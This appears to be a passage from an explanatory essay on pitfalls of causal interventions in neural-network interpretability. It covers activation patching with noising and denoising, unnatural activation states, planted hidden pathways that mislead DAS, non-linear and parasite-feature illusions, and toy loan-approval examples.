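| Values swapped one at a time | Other applicant | Noising: other's value into Bob's run | Denoising: Bob's value into the other's run |
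|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (either is enough) | Alice | neither flips | both flip |
| Employment and h (both needed) | Carl's sister, who is unemployed and rents | both flip | neither flips |

Noising misses both values in the first row and denoising misses both in the second, so a tester who doesn't know how the program is organized needs to run both tests.

Denoising can also make a late component look more self-sufficient than it is. In an invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the two words together. If we insert the neuron's value from this run into a run on two random words, the model again predicts "Prize". Inserting only the head's value doesn't restore the prediction, although the head is part of the mechanism. The neuron's value is enough because it already includes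 the head's contribution.

Mueller suggests extending the idea to cases without matched prompts by switching components off when they are active and on when they are silent. For larger sets of redundant components, a greedy search can add the component that increases the effect most at each step. More varied inputs also help distinguish components that only seem redundant. For example, a neuron that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political terms may both help a model name a country, and they may look redundant until some prompts contain only one kind of term.

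### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

Mueller's other problem is that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker would have survived without the boulder. In Lewis's account, a chain of dependences is enough for causation, so the boulder is a cause of the hiker's survival.

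The same thing can happen in a network if A affects B but also sets off something that cancels B's effect on the output. Mueller quotes conditions from Joseph Halpern that rule this out: A can bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C goes through B. Single neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many other neurons influence B and there are many paths around it. All paths do go through the full state of a layer, but that state is hard to interpret.

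This affects how researchers identify circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behavior. They often keep only components that change the output when changed alone. Earlier work examined how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit included a component in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how this component recognizes a sequence.

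Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the output to explain. This revealed a chain of earlier components that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found components that respond to numbered citations, which may only reflect the many citations in the test data. Including every local dependence would soon make a circuit unreadable. Mueller advises reading each link as a claim about its two ends only, and including some local links if the aim is to predict the model's behavior on new inputs. If the aim is only to edit or shrink the model, the components that affect the output may be enough.

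### States the network never reaches

After we put Alice's h into Bob's run, the program's memory records that Bob is male and an owner, but also that he is neither. No application could produce this state. The contradiction does no harm in the first program, because the second step reads only employment and h.

But suppose the second program, which decides by a and b, also stores h and uses it only in a final check. The check rejects a file if h contradicts the entries for sex and ownership, which never happens with a real application. Putting Alice's h into Bob's run would set it off. We would see the rejection we expected and conclude that h decides who gets a loan, although it normally plays no part. (Here, swapping in the other direction would expose the mistake. Bob's h in Alice's run should lead to acceptance, but the check rejects her too.)

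Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps easily produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first neuron's value from the state (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. For nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons, swapping values between some pair of natural states produces an unnatural one. They also found unnatural states when they applied three common methods, including DAS, to real networks.

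They call such a state harmless if what is unusual about it doesn't affect later steps, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs never use. In their worked example, three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. They take an input from class B and add the average difference between the two classes. The score rises from 0 to 0.5, entirely because of the third unit. This result supports the claim that the change is enough to produce a classification as A, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognizes A.

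In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen disabled the pathways to find out which successful interventions had relied on them. In one task, a model has to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he". They trained DAS on models with pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range or activated silent ones. Between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways. So a method that searches for an effective swap may find a pathway that the model doesn't use without the intervention.

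On this task, two common measures of how far the new activation is from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting interventions that worked through planted pathways, because these tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had more success by forcing units in later layers back into the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when individual units had left their normal range, but often failed when only the combination of their values was unusual.

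In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The main exception was a restricted version of DAS, which could not use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. About 30% of this version's successes at making verbs agree with their subjects in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such activity. The low figure for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the same check had caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways kept every unit within its normal range.

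Researchers can also train DAS to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues rewarded it for staying close to the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the states more natural without reducing accuracy, though they warn that it doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Liu and Chen penalized unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2, an older language model. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that came mainly through the planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. But when they also prevented DAS from using the genuine signal, most of its remaining successes were still false.

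### Accounts that pass too easily

A rotation is a fairly simple way to define the feature we swap. We could instead allow any reversible transformation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task then passes the swap tests on every network that solves the task.

A swap mixes part of the transformed activation for x with part of the one for r, and we then translate the mixture back into an ordinary activation. A complicated enough transformation can send each mixture to an activation that happens to make the network output the algorithm's answer. The match then comes from the transformation, so we learn nothing about the network from it.

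Sutter and colleagues note that the proof relies on extreme overfitting, and that a researcher might not be able to learn such a transformation from limited data. But they did learn one in their experiments, which used sentences like the one about John and Mary and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

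Allowing only rotations or other linear transformations blocks this proof. However, it also assumes that networks store features along straight directions, which may not always be true. And linear transformations can mislead as well. Suppose a network for the loan rule stores an applicant's address as a number a, which is −1 in the center and 1 outside, but never uses it. It stores "male or owner" as a number n, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". We compare Alice with another employed woman who rents, but who lives outside the center:

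| | a | n | a + n | a − n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The other woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Alice with the other woman's a + n | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If we treat a + n as the feature and hold a − n fixed, replacing Alice's sum with the other woman's makes Alice's n positive, and the network accepts her. The output changes only because the swap also changes n. A different address alone wouldn't get Alice accepted, because the network also rejects the other woman, who differs from her only in address. The result seems to support the clerk's colleague, who blamed Alice's address for her rejection, only because the women's sums differ due to their addresses.

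Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call a combination like this a parasite feature and prove that one can be found with linear transformations under fairly general conditions. They tested the absurd hypothesis that the language model Pythia-1B uses singular verbs with masculine subjects and plural verbs with feminine ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They used a linear transformation slightly more flexible than a rotation to find a feature, and swapping that feature's value between inputs strongly changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

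The same thing happened with a more plausible account, that a model adding two-digit numbers keeps track of whether to carry a one. If it does, then replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, with the value from 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, should change the answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that often had this effect when swapped. But when they removed the two directions involved, the model still got 98.8% of its additions right, compared with 99.1% before. So the model apparently didn't need this feature to add, although later layers may have compensated for its removal.

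They suggest checking whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output. In both parasitic cases, the two directions were at right angles. When they looked for the feature that controls verb agreement (whether the subject is singular or plural), the two directions could line up. Researchers disagree about how much such geometry proves. An earlier paper by Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions that use directions that have no effect on the rest of the network, and Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may partly lie along such directions.

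### Two inputs that are always equal

An account can also be right about which internal value matters but wrong about which input it comes from. Suppose another bank's form asks on both page 1 and page 3 whether the applicant owns property, and everyone gives the same answer both times. The bank's model copies the first answer into h and accepts the applicant if h is "yes". It stores the second answer but never uses it. Someone claims that the model copies the second answer into h.

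This account is wrong, but it predicts the right output for every applicant and every swap of h. If we put an owner's h into a renter's run, the model accepts the renter, as the account predicts. The account fails only if someone answers differently on the two pages. If they answer "yes" on page 1 and "no" on page 3, for example, the model accepts them but the account predicts a rejection.

People look inside a network to find out how it works, partly so that they can predict what it will do with new inputs, and this account would mislead them about both. One could defend the account as valid as long as the two answers always agree, but it is better to add the explicit condition "if both answers agree". Explanations of typical behavior need conditions like this anyway, because models often learn shortcuts that work on nearly all inputs. The condition prevents the wrong prediction, but the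 account still identifies the wrong answer as the cause.

This account is already wrong about the applicants we tested. Generalization is a separate problem. No set of tests can guarantee what a network does on other inputs, because one can always construct a second network that matches the first on every tested input and differs on the next.

The account passes because we changed only h. If we change the answer on page 3 and keep the one on page 1, the account predicts that the output will flip, but it stays the same. We should hold the other entry fixed because the claim is about which entry the model reads, even though no applicant would submit such a file. If the bank's software rejects forms with conflicting answers, a tester with access to the network can overwrite the stored second answer instead.
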